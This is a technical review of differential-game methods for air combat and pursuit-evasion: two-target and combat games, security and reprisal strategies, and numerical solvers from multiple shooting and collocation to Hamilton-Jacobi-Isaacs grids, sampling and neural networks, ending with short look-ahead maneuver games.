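Their program found strategies by trial and error. Each player started with three equally likely moves in every state. After each game, the program multiplied the weight of each move a player had made by a factor that depended on the result, in one example 2 for a win and 0.5 for a loss. With those factors, one win raised a move's probability from one-third to one-half. The factor was 1 for a draw and 0.99 for mutual destruction, so the scheme barely distinguished the two. After 50,000 games over about 2,000 states, which took 20 minutes on an IBM mainframe, each player had settled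 on a single move in every state. Falco and Cohen expected this result because the players moved in turn and both saw everything.

Another version of the game ran in continuous time and gave each pilot only a rough idea of where the other aircraft was. In two training runs with different random numbers, the attacker learned different habits in the same region, always turning left in one run and always flying straight ahead in the other. Both habits won about 94 percent of the time, excluding the early learning games in the first run. The defender's moves stayed almost random because it lost whatever it did. A map of outcomes can therefore be well established even when more than one strategy produces it.

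Kelley and Lefton (1978), in *A preference-ordered discrete-gaming approach to air-combat analysis*, later kept the ranking but extended it to five outcomes by separating a draw from a deliberate withdrawal. They let each aircraft choose among a few ready-made feedback rules. W. M. Getz and M. Pachter used barriers to find the zones for two-target versions of the homicidal chauffeur and the game of two cars. Heymann and colleagues note that Getz and Pachter had to simplify the shapes of the target sets considerably, and that a map of zones gives little guidance on how a player should fly inside one.

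### Combat games

Heymann, Ardema and Rajan proposed a "combat game" to supply the missing strategies. It consists of two linked games, one for each player. In A's game, A tries to bring the state into A's target set while minimizing a quantity such as time, and must keep the state out of B's target set until then. B's game is the same with the roles reversed.

The game the players play depends on the zone they start in. In A's winning zone, only A's game has a solution, so A minimizes the cost of winning and B tries to maximize it. This is an ordinary zero-sum game with an extra constraint. In the draw and mutual-destruction zones, both games have solutions, so each player minimizes his own cost and ignores the other's, which makes the game nonzero-sum.

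The constraint is unusual because it applies to the path of the state, which both players steer, yet B wins by breaking it. Heymann and colleagues therefore make A alone responsible for respecting it. A has to choose controls that keep the state out of B's target set even while B tries to push it in. The solution then includes the value of a threat, since a losing B can make A spend time on defense.

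When the winner's path ends near the overlap of the two target sets, there may be no best winning path, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. Winning paths can come closer and closer to the overlap, but the path they approach ends in mutual destruction. Heymann and colleagues solve this by requiring a safety margin around the overlap, which they suggest reading as a measure of the risk the winner accepts. A larger margin shrinks the winning zone. In the turret example with 60 and 40 degrees, if B attacks, A hits B after 3 seconds, when B's weapon is still 10 degrees short. A can therefore win with any margin up to 10 degrees.

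The combat game provides a clear strategy for a player who can win, but very little guidance in the draw zone. If the cost is time, nearly every strategy that keeps a player alive there is optimal, as the NASA paper acknowledges. Heymann and colleagues also admit that they chose their rule for these zones. They could have told each player to maximize the opponent's cost instead, but they preferred their version because it seemed closer to how people would respond. Even in the turret game, the standard conditions for optimal play were of little use once B could circle faster than A could turn, and they had to compare the costs of candidate paths directly.

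### Security strategies

In *Solution Concepts in Two-Person Multicriteria Games* (1989), Ghose and Prasad score a fight with two numbers. The sign of one shows whether A hit B, and the sign of the other shows whether B hit A. For each of A's strategies, they find the worst value of each score over everything B might do, which is the value A can guarantee with that strategy. A strategy is a Pareto-optimal security strategy if no other strategy has a better worst case on one score and at least as good a worst case on the other.

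The alternative would be to look for equilibria. Ghose (1989), in a doctoral thesis at the Indian Institute of Science, argues that the earlier solutions for combat games are mostly equilibria and have the same weaknesses. Games with two scores usually have many equilibria. If A plays its strategy from one equilibrium and B plays its strategy from another, the result may not be an equilibrium, so the players need to coordinate, which enemies can't be expected to do. An equilibrium strategy also may not give a player the best available protection against a hostile move.

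Ghose and Prasad illustrate their approach with a tiny combat game in which each side has three choices.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | A wins | A wins | B wins |
| A plays 2 | Draw | A wins | A wins |
| A plays 3 | A wins | Draw | A wins |

A cannot lose by choosing row 2 or row 3, and wins at least half the time by tossing a coin between them. If both players instead choose among their three options with equal probability, A wins two times in three, draws two times in nine and loses one time in nine. Ghose and Prasad present this risk of losing as a consequence of trying harder to win.

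But the one-in-nine figure depends on B's choices. If A mixes all three rows equally, A wins two-thirds of the time whatever B does. If B always plays column 3, however, all of A's draws become losses, and A dies one time in three. B would prefer these losses to draws, although A could then punish B's choice by playing only rows 2 and 3. So the risk A takes by leaving the safe rows depends on what B wants and what B expects A to do.

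This game also fits none of the four zones. A can guarantee at least a draw but has no single move that guarantees a win, and B has no single move that guarantees survival. Because the two players' guarantees may not match, a map that assigns one outcome to each starting state can be misleading. Ghose worked out conditions under which the two sides' secured draw and mutual-destruction zones do match in two-target games, a question he says earlier analysts had overlooked.

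*Multicriteria goal games* (1998) points out that the guarantee from a security strategy applies to average scores. With mixed strategies, a player who fights only once can do worse than the "guaranteed" value, and a pilot fights a given duel only once. *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games* (2014) reports that the main criticism of games with several scores is that their solutions are usually not unique, which makes them hard to apply.

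The guarantee can also be too pessimistic, because B's most damaging reply on one score may differ from its most damaging reply on the other, and B can make only one reply in a fight. Ghose and Prasad's method in effect gives B a separate strategy for each score. It combines the scores using weights, solves the resulting zero-sum game, and repeats this for other weights. Ghose showed that a finite number of weightings is enough for matrix games, but did not work out how to find them. The method works for differential games only when the set of guarantees has a suitable shape, and Ghose left the procedures for computing his alternative to future work. Shinar and colleagues found the approach interesting but complained that the published example did not demonstrate its advantage.

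### Reprisal strategies

Security strategies protect a player from the worst possible opponent, but a real opponent may be much weaker. Kelley, Lefton and E. M. Cliff proposed reprisal strategies, in which a player gives up optimal play against a perfect opponent to exploit an imperfect one. The pursuer in the 5 km example does this by guessing the evader's crossing course. Such a player only has to solve an optimal control problem, which is much easier than solving a game.

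Ghose and Prasad's table shows the risks of a reprisal. Suppose B habitually plays column 1. A wins half of those fights by tossing a coin between the safe rows, and all of them by always playing row 3. If B notices and switches to column 2, every fight becomes a draw, so A loses its even chance of winning but survives. Row 1 also beats column 1 every time, but if B switches to column 3, A dies. A cautious player can therefore look for reprisals among its safe strategies first.

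Shinar and colleagues accept the idea but warn that a player cannot count on an opponent to keep making the same predictable mistake. The opponent might also make a mistake on purpose to draw the player into a reprisal. The player has to keep checking the assumption and be ready to drop it, but the theory of reprisals gives no rule for when to do so.

### Why long-range fights begin in the draw zone

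Josef Shinar and A. Davidovitz had earlier worked out all four zones for a simplified fight between two identical aircraft. The aircraft move as in the game of two identical cars, and each carries a missile that can attack from any direction and guides itself after launch. Each target set is the region from which the missile is certain to hit. The missile's range depends on the direction the target is facing, which they approximated with simple formulas. Their analysis, published in full in 1989, gives a complete map of the winning zone for each aircraft, the draw zone, and the region of mutual destruction.

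By then Shinar himself doubted the most natural reading of such a map, that an aircraft starting in its winning zone will win. If the fight starts in the winning zone of one aircraft, Blue, then according to the map the other aircraft, Red, can't reach the region from which its missile is certain to hit. But Red can still fire from farther out, where its missile will hit Blue if Blue takes no action. Blue survives by evading the missile, but may miss its own chance to fire while doing so, and Red may even leave Blue's winning zone in the meantime. Even a missile that misses can therefore prevent the victory that the two-target game guarantees, because the game ends at a firing position and leaves out what the missiles do afterward.

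With long-range missiles, the draw zone matters more than the winning zones. Shinar, Siegel and Gold argue that most such fights start beyond visual range and therefore in the draw zone, so the only guaranteed result is a draw. They call this result "clearly unacceptable" operationally, since a guaranteed draw doesn't justify the cost of the fighters and missiles.

A simple version of the choice shows why the theory stops there. Suppose each pilot in the draw zone can either break off in time or press the attack to the end. A pilot who breaks off in time survives whatever the other does, and the result is a draw. Pressing gains nothing against an opponent who breaks off, and if both press, both may die. A pilot who prefers a draw to mutual destruction should therefore break off, and a pilot with the opposite preference should press. A win is possible only if the opponent makes a mistake,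 such as breaking off too late.

Neither pilot can be sure which preference the other has, so the theory can't predict what happens beyond the guaranteed draw. Analysts can avoid this difficulty by making the game zero-sum, but Falco and Cohen noticed in 1972 that this has a strange consequence. The two pilots' rankings must then be exact opposites, so if A ranks the outcomes as win, draw, mutual destruction, loss, B must prefer mutual destruction to a draw. The model also assumes that each pilot knows the other's ranking.

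Other researchers had used the difference between the two missiles' miss distances as a zero-sum payoff, or had given each side its own payoff that accounted for the missile's lethal range. Shinar and colleagues object that both approaches fixed the moment of firing in advance, which removed the most important decision in the fight. Later models based on influence diagrams let the roles change during the fight as the model updates its estimate of who threatens whom.

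### A program that assumes an opponent

Shinar and colleagues first changed Blue's goal to maximizing the probability of shooting Red down while keeping its own probability of survival above a level that the pilot chooses. A level of 1 means that the pilot prefers any draw to mutual destruction, and a level of 0 means the reverse. The new problem always has a solution, but from the draw zone the best probability of a win may be zero, because an opponent who evades perfectly always survives. Blue can do better only if Red makes errors, so the problem becomes one of finding reprisals.

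Their prototype Pilot Advisory System was meant to look for such reprisals in real time. Because nobody could solve the full game, they split it into subgames, each with an assumption about how the opponent behaves. In an aggressive subgame, the program looks for the earliest shot that would succeed against an opponent who behaves as assumed. In a defensive subgame, it calculates how long Blue can wait before having to escape a missile that Red is assumed to have fired. With one side's behavior fixed, the program can simulate the missile's flight repeatedly until it finds the borderline between a hit and a miss. That borderline plays the same role as the barrier in a game of kind, but only for that one assumed opponent.

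The program then uses a set of rules to combine the answers. It first checks for a plan that completes Blue's attack before Blue has to escape. If it finds none, it offers the pilot alternatives that range from leaving at once to accepting a stated risk, and it warns him if no plan meets his limits. It recalculates throughout the fight so that it can exploit any mistake Red makes.

The program assigns a probability to each of four types of Red, from very cautious to strongly aggressive, and adds a probability that Red fires at any given distance. These assumptions come partly from intelligence and partly from the pilot's intuition, and Shinar and colleagues say that the pilot has to guess some of them. He can partly check a guess by comparing the path Red flies with the expected one.

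They called their results exploratory, since both aircraft flew at constant speed and one altitude. In their examples, a small difference in speed determined whether the program could find a plan for both winning and surviving. They described such a plan as guaranteeing a "safe winning", but the guarantee holds only if the opponent behaves as assumed, in particular by waiting for a warning before evading. Their own argument about the draw zone implies that an opponent who evades perfectly from the start would still escape.

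The program also assumed that Red had only a conventional fire-control computer and a rule of thumb for when to shoot. If Red had the same program, the two sides would face the endless regress of beliefs that Ciletti and Starr described in 1970, and dividing the fight into subgames would not prevent it.

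## How are the games solved for realistic aircraft, and why does it take so long?

Shinar, Siegel and Gold's program had to assume how the opponent would fly because nobody could solve the full game for realistic aircraft. Today a computer can find one pair of optimal paths from one starting position in seconds if it starts from a good first guess. A feedback strategy is much harder to compute because it has to cover every state. For two point-mass aircraft, the standard method would need about 16 petabytes of memory and take several centuries.

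### One pair of paths from one start

Isaacs's method traces paths backward from capture, so the analyst can't choose where they begin. To find the paths from a given start, the analyst has to satisfy conditions at both ends. The start fixes the states, and the target set fixes the direction of the value function's gradient at capture.

Engineers call the gradient's entries costates. In the chase with instant turns, the costate for distance is 1/60 second per meter, so moving the evader 60 m farther away delays capture by one second. Costates are much harder to guess for real aircraft. Few pilots could say how much a one-degree change in climb angle, made 20 seconds before capture, would change the capture time.

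A problem with conditions at both ends is called a two-point boundary-value problem. In the MIT master's thesis *Numerical Solution Methods for Differential Game Problems*, Johnson (2009) counts 2N + 2 unknowns for a game with N states: the N states, their N costates, the capture time and one number that sets the length of the gradient at capture. Two point-mass aircraft have 12 states, so a program has to find 26 unknowns that satisfy 26 conditions at once.

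The simplest approach, called shooting, is to guess the starting costates and the capture time, simulate forward, measure how far the result misses the end conditions, and correct the guess. It is unreliable because errors in the costates tend to grow. Suppose an aircraft holds 250 m/s in a hard turn, with fixed thrust and with drag equal to its weight. Drag rises with the square of speed, so if the aircraft flies slightly too fast, the excess speed shrinks by about 8 percent per second. The costate equation contains the same term with the opposite sign, so an error in the speed costate grows by about 8 percent per second and is about 110 times larger after a minute.

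Multiple shooting limits this growth by splitting the path into segments. The program guesses the states and costates at the start of each segment, simulates each one separately, and adjusts the guesses until the segments join. In the example, the error only doubles over a ten-second segment.

Breitner, Pesch and Grimm used multiple shooting in 1993 to solve a game between a realistic missile and a high-performance aircraft in a vertical plane. According to Johnson, they wanted to bring differential games closer to the complexity that engineers could already handle in optimal control. Their solution was accurate but took a lot of preparation. When an aircraft reaches a limit, such as the maximum airflow pressure, different equations apply until it leaves that limit. The analyst has to work out the order of these stretches before running the program.

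Such problems are still hard to solve. *Flyby Distance Pursuit for Guarding a Target with an Inferior Guard* (Israeli, Shaferman and Golan, 2026) studies a fast attacker flying toward a fixed target and a slower guard trying to intercept it. Both move in a horizontal plane without thrust, so drag slows them, and it slows them more when they turn. The payoff is the smallest distance between them during the flight. Recording that distance takes an extra state variable, and the full problem has 19 boundary conditions.

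To get a first guess, Israeli and colleagues began with a version in which turning adds almost no drag. Each player then either turns as hard as possible or flies straight, which leaves very few numbers to find. They restored the drag in small steps, using each solution as the first guess for the next. Johnson recommends the same method, called continuation, for moving the players to starting positions from which the program can't solve the game directly.

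When the attacker could arrive at any speed, this work found four types of solution. Two are only local saddle points, where neither player gains from a small change of path but the attacker would gain from a completely different one. Israeli and colleagues suspect that the guard can force whichever of the other two is better for it, but they can't prove it. The boundary conditions are only necessary conditions, so a path that satisfies them may not solve the whole game.

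### Letting an optimizer do half the work

Problems with one decision-maker can be solved more easily by collocation. The program describes a path by its values at a limited number of moments, joins them with simple curves, and treats the equations of motion as constraints. A general-purpose optimizer then adjusts all the numbers at once, without costates and from a fairly rough first guess. But an optimizer either minimizes or maximizes, and a game requires both. Johnson notes that Breitner ruled out such direct methods for pursuit games altogether.

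Horie (2002), in *Collocation With Nonlinear Programming for Two-Sided Flight Path Optimization*, a thesis at the University of Illinois, found a compromise called semidirect collocation. The optimizer chooses the controls for one player, such as the pursuer. The evader's controls come from the necessary conditions, so the evader's costates are added to the problem as extra states. For two point-mass aircraft, the problem then has 18 variables at each moment (12 states and 6 costates) instead of 24.

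Horie checked the method on the homicidal chauffeur game, a ballistic interception and a spacecraft interception before applying it to realistic fighter models in three dimensions. The harder problems still needed a reasonable first guess, which a genetic algorithm supplied by generating many candidate solutions, then repeatedly combining and altering the best ones.

Horie and his supervisor, Bruce Conway, published the fighter results in *Optimal fighter pursuit-evasion maneuvers found via two-sided optimization* (2006). They solved the game for various initial positions and velocities of the evader. On the optimal paths, the aircraft first changed direction rapidly, then maneuvered mostly vertically. The constant-speed games in a horizontal plane can't produce the vertical maneuvers, which is one good reason to use the more difficult model.

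Semidirect collocation still needs a guess for one player's costates, which is its weak point. Carr, Cobb and colleagues (2018), in *Solution of a Pursuit–Evasion Game Using a Near-Optimal Strategy*, get that guess from an easier problem. In their missile-evasion game, the pursuer's best play is close to proportional navigation, which means turning at a rate proportional to how fast the line to the target rotates. If the pursuer follows this rule, only the evader's maneuvers need to be optimized. Solving that problem gives estimated costates, which they use to start solving the full game.

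In *Numerical Solution of a Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game Involving Two Spacecraft*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared the speed and accuracy of solution methods on eight versions of a 500-second chase in low Earth orbit. Semidirect collocation took 1.9 to 5.3 seconds and satisfied its constraints to within 3 × 10⁻⁹, but it did not converge on any of the eight when they tightened the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁶. Their own hybrid method, which finds a rough solution with an optimizer and then refines it by multiple shooting, took 0.2 to 1.9 seconds, with errors below 10⁻¹⁴.

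Sun and colleagues also turned the search for a saddle point into two ordinary optimizations. In one, the pursuer commits to a schedule and the evader picks the best reply. In the other, the evader commits first. If both give the same payoff, the two schedules form a saddle point; otherwise none exists. The run times are encouraging, but a fighter problem would probably take longer, because the spacecraft equations are linear and include no drag, stall or load limits.

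### What the MIT comparison found

Johnson tested whether ordinary engineering software could solve such games. He was interested in an escort ship protecting a surfaced submarine, and he tried three methods on simple textbook games rather than on aircraft. The boundary-value method worked for the homicidal chauffeur game only when the first guess already had the right shape, a hard turn followed by a straight line.

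His second method, developed by Tuomas Raivio, avoids costates. The program fixes a path for the evader and finds the pursuer's quickest interception. It then calculates how the payoff would change if the capture point moved, changes the evader's path in the direction that helps the evader most, and repeats.

Johnson tried it on four chauffeur games in which the pursuer moves at 3 m/s with a turning radius of 3 m, the evader moves at 1 m/s, and the capture radius is 1 m. For comparison, the last column gives the exact time for the direct turn, which Mahapatra and colleagues proved optimal where it works.

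| Evader's start relative to the pursuer | Rounds | Johnson's capture time | Exact time for a direct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m ahead, 4 m to the left | 5 | 2.51 s | 2.50 s |
| 7 m behind | 10 | 8.98 s | 8.93 s |
| 2.5 m ahead, 7.5 m to the left | 6 | 4.14 s | 4.12 s |
| 1 m behind, 3 m to the left | 7 | 9.76 s | Direct turn fails |

In the first three games, the method's answer is within 1 percent of the exact one. In the second, a left turn and a right turn are equally good, and the program's initial guess determined which one it returned. In the last game, the evader starts inside the pursuer's turning circle. The evader should move toward the pursuer and force it to drive away before coming back, but the method returned a path where the evader doesn't do this, so the computed time is not the value of the game.

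The method was also unreliable in a game about guarding a target. It converged for one target position but oscillated around the solution for another. Johnson considered this a serious concern for problems with realistic thrust and drag.

Even a perfect result from these methods is an open-loop schedule for one starting state. If the opponent departs from that schedule, the program has to solve the game again from the new state. Moving-horizon play builds on this idea.

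An analyst could instead solve the game from many starts in advance and store the answers. But with nine state variables and only five values of each, there are about 2 million starts. At five seconds each, solving them all would take one processor 113 days. The grid would still be coarse, since five values of distance spread over 20 km are 5 km apart. If the game is defined to end with capture, it also has no solution from starts where the evader can escape, so the program would fail there. The program can also fail because of a poor first guess, and the analyst may not know which has happened.

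### A rule for every state

The standard way to get a feedback strategy is to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation on a grid of points across the state space. The program stores one number at each point, initially the distance between the aircraft minus the capture radius. It then steps backward in time. At each step, it estimates the gradient at every point from the neighboring points, uses the gradient to find the best controls for both players, and updates the number.

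After enough steps to cover 20 seconds, the number at each point is the smallest gap the pursuer can force within 20 seconds, minus the capture radius. If it is zero or negative, the pursuer can force capture in that time. As the steps cover more time, the contour where the number is zero converges to the barrier, if there is one. Finding the best control for any state then takes only a lookup and a short calculation, so nearly all the computation happens before the fight begins.

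The calculation is quick for small games. For a three-state game between two rockets in a plane, *HJ-Gauss* reports that a conventional solver handled a grid of 91,125 points in 1.3 seconds, or about 70,000 points per second. In *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs*, Bui, Monckton and Chen (2025) solved a six-state game on a much larger grid of about 819 million points in three hours, or about 76,000 points per second. The table uses this speed to estimate how long other games would take with 50 points per axis.

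| Game | States | Grid points | Memory for one value each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicidal chauffeur | 2 | 2,500 | 20 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds |
| Two cars at constant speed | 3 | 125,000 | 1 megabyte | 1.6 seconds |
| Two cars that can change speed | 5 | 313 million | 2.5 gigabytes | 1.1 hours |
| Two point-mass aircraft | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 16 petabytes | 800 years |

The estimate for aircraft is optimistic. Each extra dimension adds neighbors that the program has to check. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so halving the spacing in nine dimensions multiplies the number of points by 512 and the work by about 1,000. Fifty points per axis is also coarse, because over 20 km the points are about 400 m apart, which is more than the 300 m capture radius in the earlier chases.

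Bui and colleagues put the current limit for this kind of solver at six or seven dimensions. They reached six partly by using only eight points on one velocity axis and seven on the other. These points are 1.7 to 2 m/s apart, in a game where the faster player's top speed is 6 m/s. A grid solution approaches the true value as the grid gets finer, so the spacing limits the accuracy of any guarantee computed on a coarse grid.

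### Splitting the game

One way to reduce the computation is to break a large game into smaller ones. Bui and colleagues do this for a defending drone that must catch an attacking drone before the attacker reaches a protected area. A full model of the two quadrotors would have 24 states, 12 for each. They first cut this to nine by leaving out rotation and letting the attacker change its velocity instantly, so the defender has a position and a velocity in three dimensions while the attacker has only a position. This makes the modeled attacker more agile than a real drone, so a defender that can win in the model should also win against a real attacker.

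They then divide the nine-state game into a horizontal game with six states and a vertical one with three. To capture the attacker, the defender must be close enough to it horizontally and vertically at the same time, and solving the two games separately doesn't ensure this. The defender might reach the attacker's height, overshoot because it can't stop at once, and only later catch up horizontally.

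To prevent this, Bui and colleagues replace each capture zone with a smaller one, containing only states from which the defender can stay close enough from then on, whatever the attacker does. The defender can then reach the two zones in either order. Bui and colleagues prove that the defender wins if it starts in its winning region in both games and can close the height gap before the attacker could reach the protected area.

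The guarantee is cautious, so the defender may also win from starting points that the method leaves out. Even with a top speed twice the attacker's, the simulated defender could guarantee staying within 3 m of the attacker horizontally for only 2.5 seconds. When Bui and colleagues added obstacles, no zone existed where it could stay that close indefinitely. They had to let the defender accelerate harder and cut the attacker's top horizontal speed from 3 to 2 m/s. The defender then caught the attacker in a physics simulator, with exact knowledge of both drones' states.

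This split would be harder for fighters. The drones' horizontal and vertical speed limits are separate, but an aircraft has only one lift force, and the bank angle divides it between turning and climbing. An analyst could reserve part of the lift for each game. A pursuer with 5 g of lift can always supply 4 g sideways and 3 g upward together, which combine to exactly 5 g. But in level flight it could use 4.9 g sideways, so reserving lift for the vertical game reduces its turning force by almost a fifth. For the guarantee to hold, the analyst would also have to assume the evader has the full 5 g in both games. Speed is another problem, because a hard turn adds drag and leaves less speed for climbing.

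### Approximating the game around one path

Another remedy is to approximate the game near a single pair of paths. In a linear-quadratic game, the equations of motion are linear and the payoff is built from squares:

ds/dt = As + Bu + Cw

J = ∫ (sᵀQs + uᵀRu − wᵀNw) dt

A, B and C are matrices that describe how the state and the controls affect the motion. Q, R and N set the penalties for a large state and for large controls. The value is then V = sᵀPs, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation reduces to an ordinary differential equation for the matrix P:

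−dP/dt = AᵀP + PA + Q − P(BR⁻¹Bᵀ − CN⁻¹Cᵀ)P

The pursuer's feedback rule is u = −R⁻¹BᵀPs. No grid is necessary. For nine states, P contains only 45 different numbers.

A fight between aircraft isn't linear, but an analyst can guess a path for each player, approximate the motion and payoff around these paths, solve the resulting linear-quadratic game, move the paths toward the solution, and repeat. With nine states, the approximate value at each moment takes 55 numbers, of which 45 are in P, nine give the slope and one gives the level. A 20-second fight in steps of a tenth of a second therefore takes about 11,000 numbers. The work per step grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, so going from three states to nine multiplies it by 27. On a grid with 50 points per axis, the same change multiplies the number of points by almost 16 billion.

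The result is only reliable near the chosen paths, and there is no general bound on the error if the opponent flies somewhere else. A quadratic function has no kinks, so the approximation can't represent a dispersal line and will follow whichever side of the line the first guess was on. The method also replaces hard limits, such as the maximum load factor, with penalties for large controls, unless the analyst adds steps to enforce them.

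Early researchers used a related technique, differential dynamic programming, which also approximates the value by a quadratic around a path. Johnson describes how Järmark, Merz and Breakwell applied it to a tail chase with changing speeds in a horizontal plane. Hillberg and Järmark solved a similar problem with realistic thrust and drag data. Johnson says that researchers abandoned the technique because of the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in computation as the number of states increases. That objection applies much more to dynamic programming on a grid than to this local version.

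Israeli and colleagues note that engineers in air and missile defense have mostly applied differential games to problems they could linearize, often the last moments of an interception. Both players are then close to a predictable course, so a local approximation is reasonable. The approximation is much less suitable for a fight in which both aircraft turn through large angles.

### Sampling instead of a grid

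*HJ-Gauss* replaces the grid with random samples. It adds a small amount of smoothing, δ, to the equation, which rounds off the kinks in the value. Near any given state, it also replaces the effect of both players' best controls with a simpler quadratic term, whose strength is a number k. With k held fixed, the value for a game lasting a time t has a formula:

V(s) = −(1/k) log( average of exp(−k g(y)) )

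Here g is the distance to the target set, negative inside it, and each y is a random state drawn from a bell curve around s with variance δt. The average gives most weight to nearby states with low g, which favor the pursuer, when k is positive, and to those with high g, which favor the evader, when k is negative. The program computes V and its gradient, uses them to update k, and repeats.

Memory then depends on the number of samples times the number of states. In the largest test, 14 pursuers chased one evader in two dimensions, with three states per vehicle and 45 in total. The program used 7.2 megabytes per iteration and finished in about 12.6 seconds on a desktop processor.

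This speed is useful only if the answer is right, which the test could not confirm. No reference solution exists for 45 states, so the test measured only whether successive iterations agreed with each other. They agreed to within 0.06 percent, but iterations can converge on a wrong answer. The test states were also spread over such a wide area that few were likely to lie near the boundary of capture, where errors are usually largest.

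The accuracy is easier to judge in the three-state tests, where a grid solution is available for comparison. In the game of two cars, the average error was about 2 percent when the headings were equal and 13 percent when they were at right angles. The largest error at right angles was 1.35, in a game with a capture radius of 1.5. The recomputed barrier therefore has the same general shape as the standard one but doesn't match it closely everywhere. Averaging the results of 30 runs didn't remove the difference. For the rocket game, sampling took 129 seconds to evaluate 15,625 states, about 600 times as long per state as the grid.

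The paper's error bound has four parts. Running more iterations reduces the first, and the second falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Less smoothing reduces the third, but in the worst case, halving the smoothing parameter δ can square the number of samples required. The fourth comes from holding k fixed, and more computing cannot remove it.

Using this bound, the program reports a state as undetermined if its computed value is closer to zero than the total error. Otherwise, the sign of the value shows who wins, with a stated probability of being right. The undetermined band must extend at least as far from zero as the largest error. In the two-car game the value can never be below −1.5, so with an error of 1.35 the program could certify almost no state as a capture.

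*HJ-Gauss* also includes a safety analysis of 100,000 simulated starlings under attack by predators. It solves a separate four-state game for each flock, rather than one large game, and checks the birds against the results. The test therefore depends on splitting the problem as well as on sampling.

### Training a network to approximate the solution

A neural network can store a complicated function in far fewer numbers than a grid. In DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, the network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of the value. Training picks random states, measures how far the estimate is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce that error, so it needs no reference solution. According to *HJ-Gauss*, the method has reached nine or ten dimensions, but its accuracy falls as the number of dimensions grows.

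Nine dimensions would be enough for two point-mass aircraft, but the high-dimensional DeepReach tests involved vehicles avoiding collisions, not fighters. Errors can also be large in particular places even when the average mismatch is small. Networks tend to smooth out kinks and jumps, which in a pursuit game are often where a player has to make the most important decision.

Johnson's third method trains networks to choose controls directly. Each player has its own network, and an optimizer improves the two in turn, each against the other's latest version. For the homicidal chauffeur, training from ten starting positions took fewer than six rounds. The trained networks gave a feedback rule that could handle other starts in the same region, and Johnson didn't have to work out the form of the solution in advance. He thought this method had the most potential for large problems, although it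 often stopped at solutions that weren't optimal.

A game based on a football kick return showed why. The runner is 10 percent faster than the tackler and starts directly in front of him. The runner should head straight at the tackler, then swerve past him on either side. The runner's network settled on one side, and the tackler's network learned to move there early. If the tackler's network trained too heavily on that side, the runner could go the other way in the next round and get past him. When two choices are equally good, an opponent can exploit a network that always makes the same one.

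Random testing gives a limited check on networks of this kind. If a strategy succeeds from all 3,000 random starts in a test, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that it fails from fewer than one start in 1,000. But this result applies only to the opponent used in the test, and a real opponent would look for the starts where the strategy fails.

A stronger check is to search for the opponent that does best against the trained network. Bernhard pointed out that the worst opponent for a fixed feedback rule is some open-loop schedule. The trained network's rule is fixed, so finding that schedule from a given start is an ordinary optimal control problem, which collocation can handle without guessing costates. The optimizer may miss the worst schedule, so this check is better at exposing a bad strategy than confirming a good one.

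## How do short look-ahead games choose the next maneuver?

An aircraft in a fight can't wait for these solvers, so engineers often replace the full game with a very small one. A program lists a few maneuvers for each aircraft, predicts where every pair of maneuvers would leave them a moment later, and scores each predicted position. It solves the table of scores as a game, flies the recommended maneuver for a moment, then starts again from the new position.

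Control engineers call this repetition a moving or receding horizon. Karelahti (2008), in *Lectio Praecursoria*, the opening lecture of a doctoral defence, compares it to driving on an unfamiliar, winding road, where the driver plans only as far ahead as he can see. Each plan is an open-loop schedule, but the program keeps replanning from the actual state, so the procedure works as a feedback strategy. Karelahti argues that pilots and guidance systems don't need a globally optimal strategy and that a good approximation is usually enough.

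Short look-ahead games draw as much on chess programs as on Isaacs's work. *On the Navigation Algorithm for Air-to-Air Combat Using a Game Tree Search* (Sakamoto, 1983) uses a search procedure from artificial intelligence because it handles nonlinear equations and boundary conditions much more easily than a differential game does.

### Scoring a position

Many programs use some version of this score for aircraft A:

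score = (1 − (bearing + angle-off) / 180°) × exp(−|distance − d| / K)

Here d is the best distance for firing a cannon, and K controls how quickly the score fades as the aircraft move closer or farther than d. *Effectiveness of autonomous decision-making for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles in dogfight engagements* (Ramírez López and Żbikowski, 2018) sets d to 700 m and K to 600 m. The score is 1 when A is 700 m directly behind B and pointing at it, and −1 when the positions are reversed. If A is 1,300 m away with a bearing of 20 degrees and an angle-off of 40 degrees, it scores about 0.25.

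B's bearing and angle-off always add up to 360 degrees minus A's total, so B's score is the negative of A's. This makes the look-ahead game zero-sum, regardless of the pilots' actual goals.

The formula goes back to the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic, a NASA project of the 1970s. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin and Fogel, 1975) describes the project. The original formula lowered the score only when the aircraft were too far apart. Ramírez López and Żbikowski added a penalty for being too close, to account for the risk of hitting the target or its debris.

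### Solving the table

Suppose each aircraft can turn left or right, and the program has predicted these scores for A, on an arbitrary scale:

| | B turns left | B turns right |
|---|---|---|
| A turns left | 4 | 1 |
| A turns right | 2 | 3 |

No pair of choices is a saddle point. If both turn left, B would rather turn right. If B turns right, A would rather turn right too, but then B would prefer left, and A would switch back to left.

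The solution is for both sides to choose at random. If A turns left with probability p, its average score is 4p + 2(1 − p) when B turns left and p + 3(1 − p) when B turns right. Both equal 2.5 at p = 1/4. Similarly, B can hold A to an average of 2.5 by turning left half the time, so the value of the table is 2.5. For larger tables, a linear program finds A's probabilities by maximizing v, subject to A's average score being at least v against each of B's maneuvers.

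To choose randomly, the aircraft's computer draws a number at each decision and flies the maneuver assigned to that number. Knowing the probabilities doesn't help B unless it can predict the draw. But the 2.5 is only an average. At each decision there is a one-in-eight chance that A turns left while B turns right, and A scores 1. If A always turned right, it would never score less than 2.

Real aircraft also take time to carry out a randomly drawn maneuver. A program that decides every 0.6 seconds will switch sides about every 1.6 seconds on average. Reversing a level 9 g turn means rolling through about 167 degrees, which takes 0.7 seconds at 230 degrees per second, the maximum roll rate in Ramírez López and Żbikowski's simulation. The aircraft would therefore still be rolling at the next draw, and the opponent could see this.

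If A has to choose first and B sees the choice, the best payoff A can guarantee is 2. If B has to choose first, A can get 3. Srivastava and Surana (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Tactical Maneuvering*, warn that programs are biased in this way when they treat simultaneous moves as if the players took turns. A program that assumes the opponent will see its move first plays too defensively, and one that assumes it will see the opponent's move first plays too aggressively.

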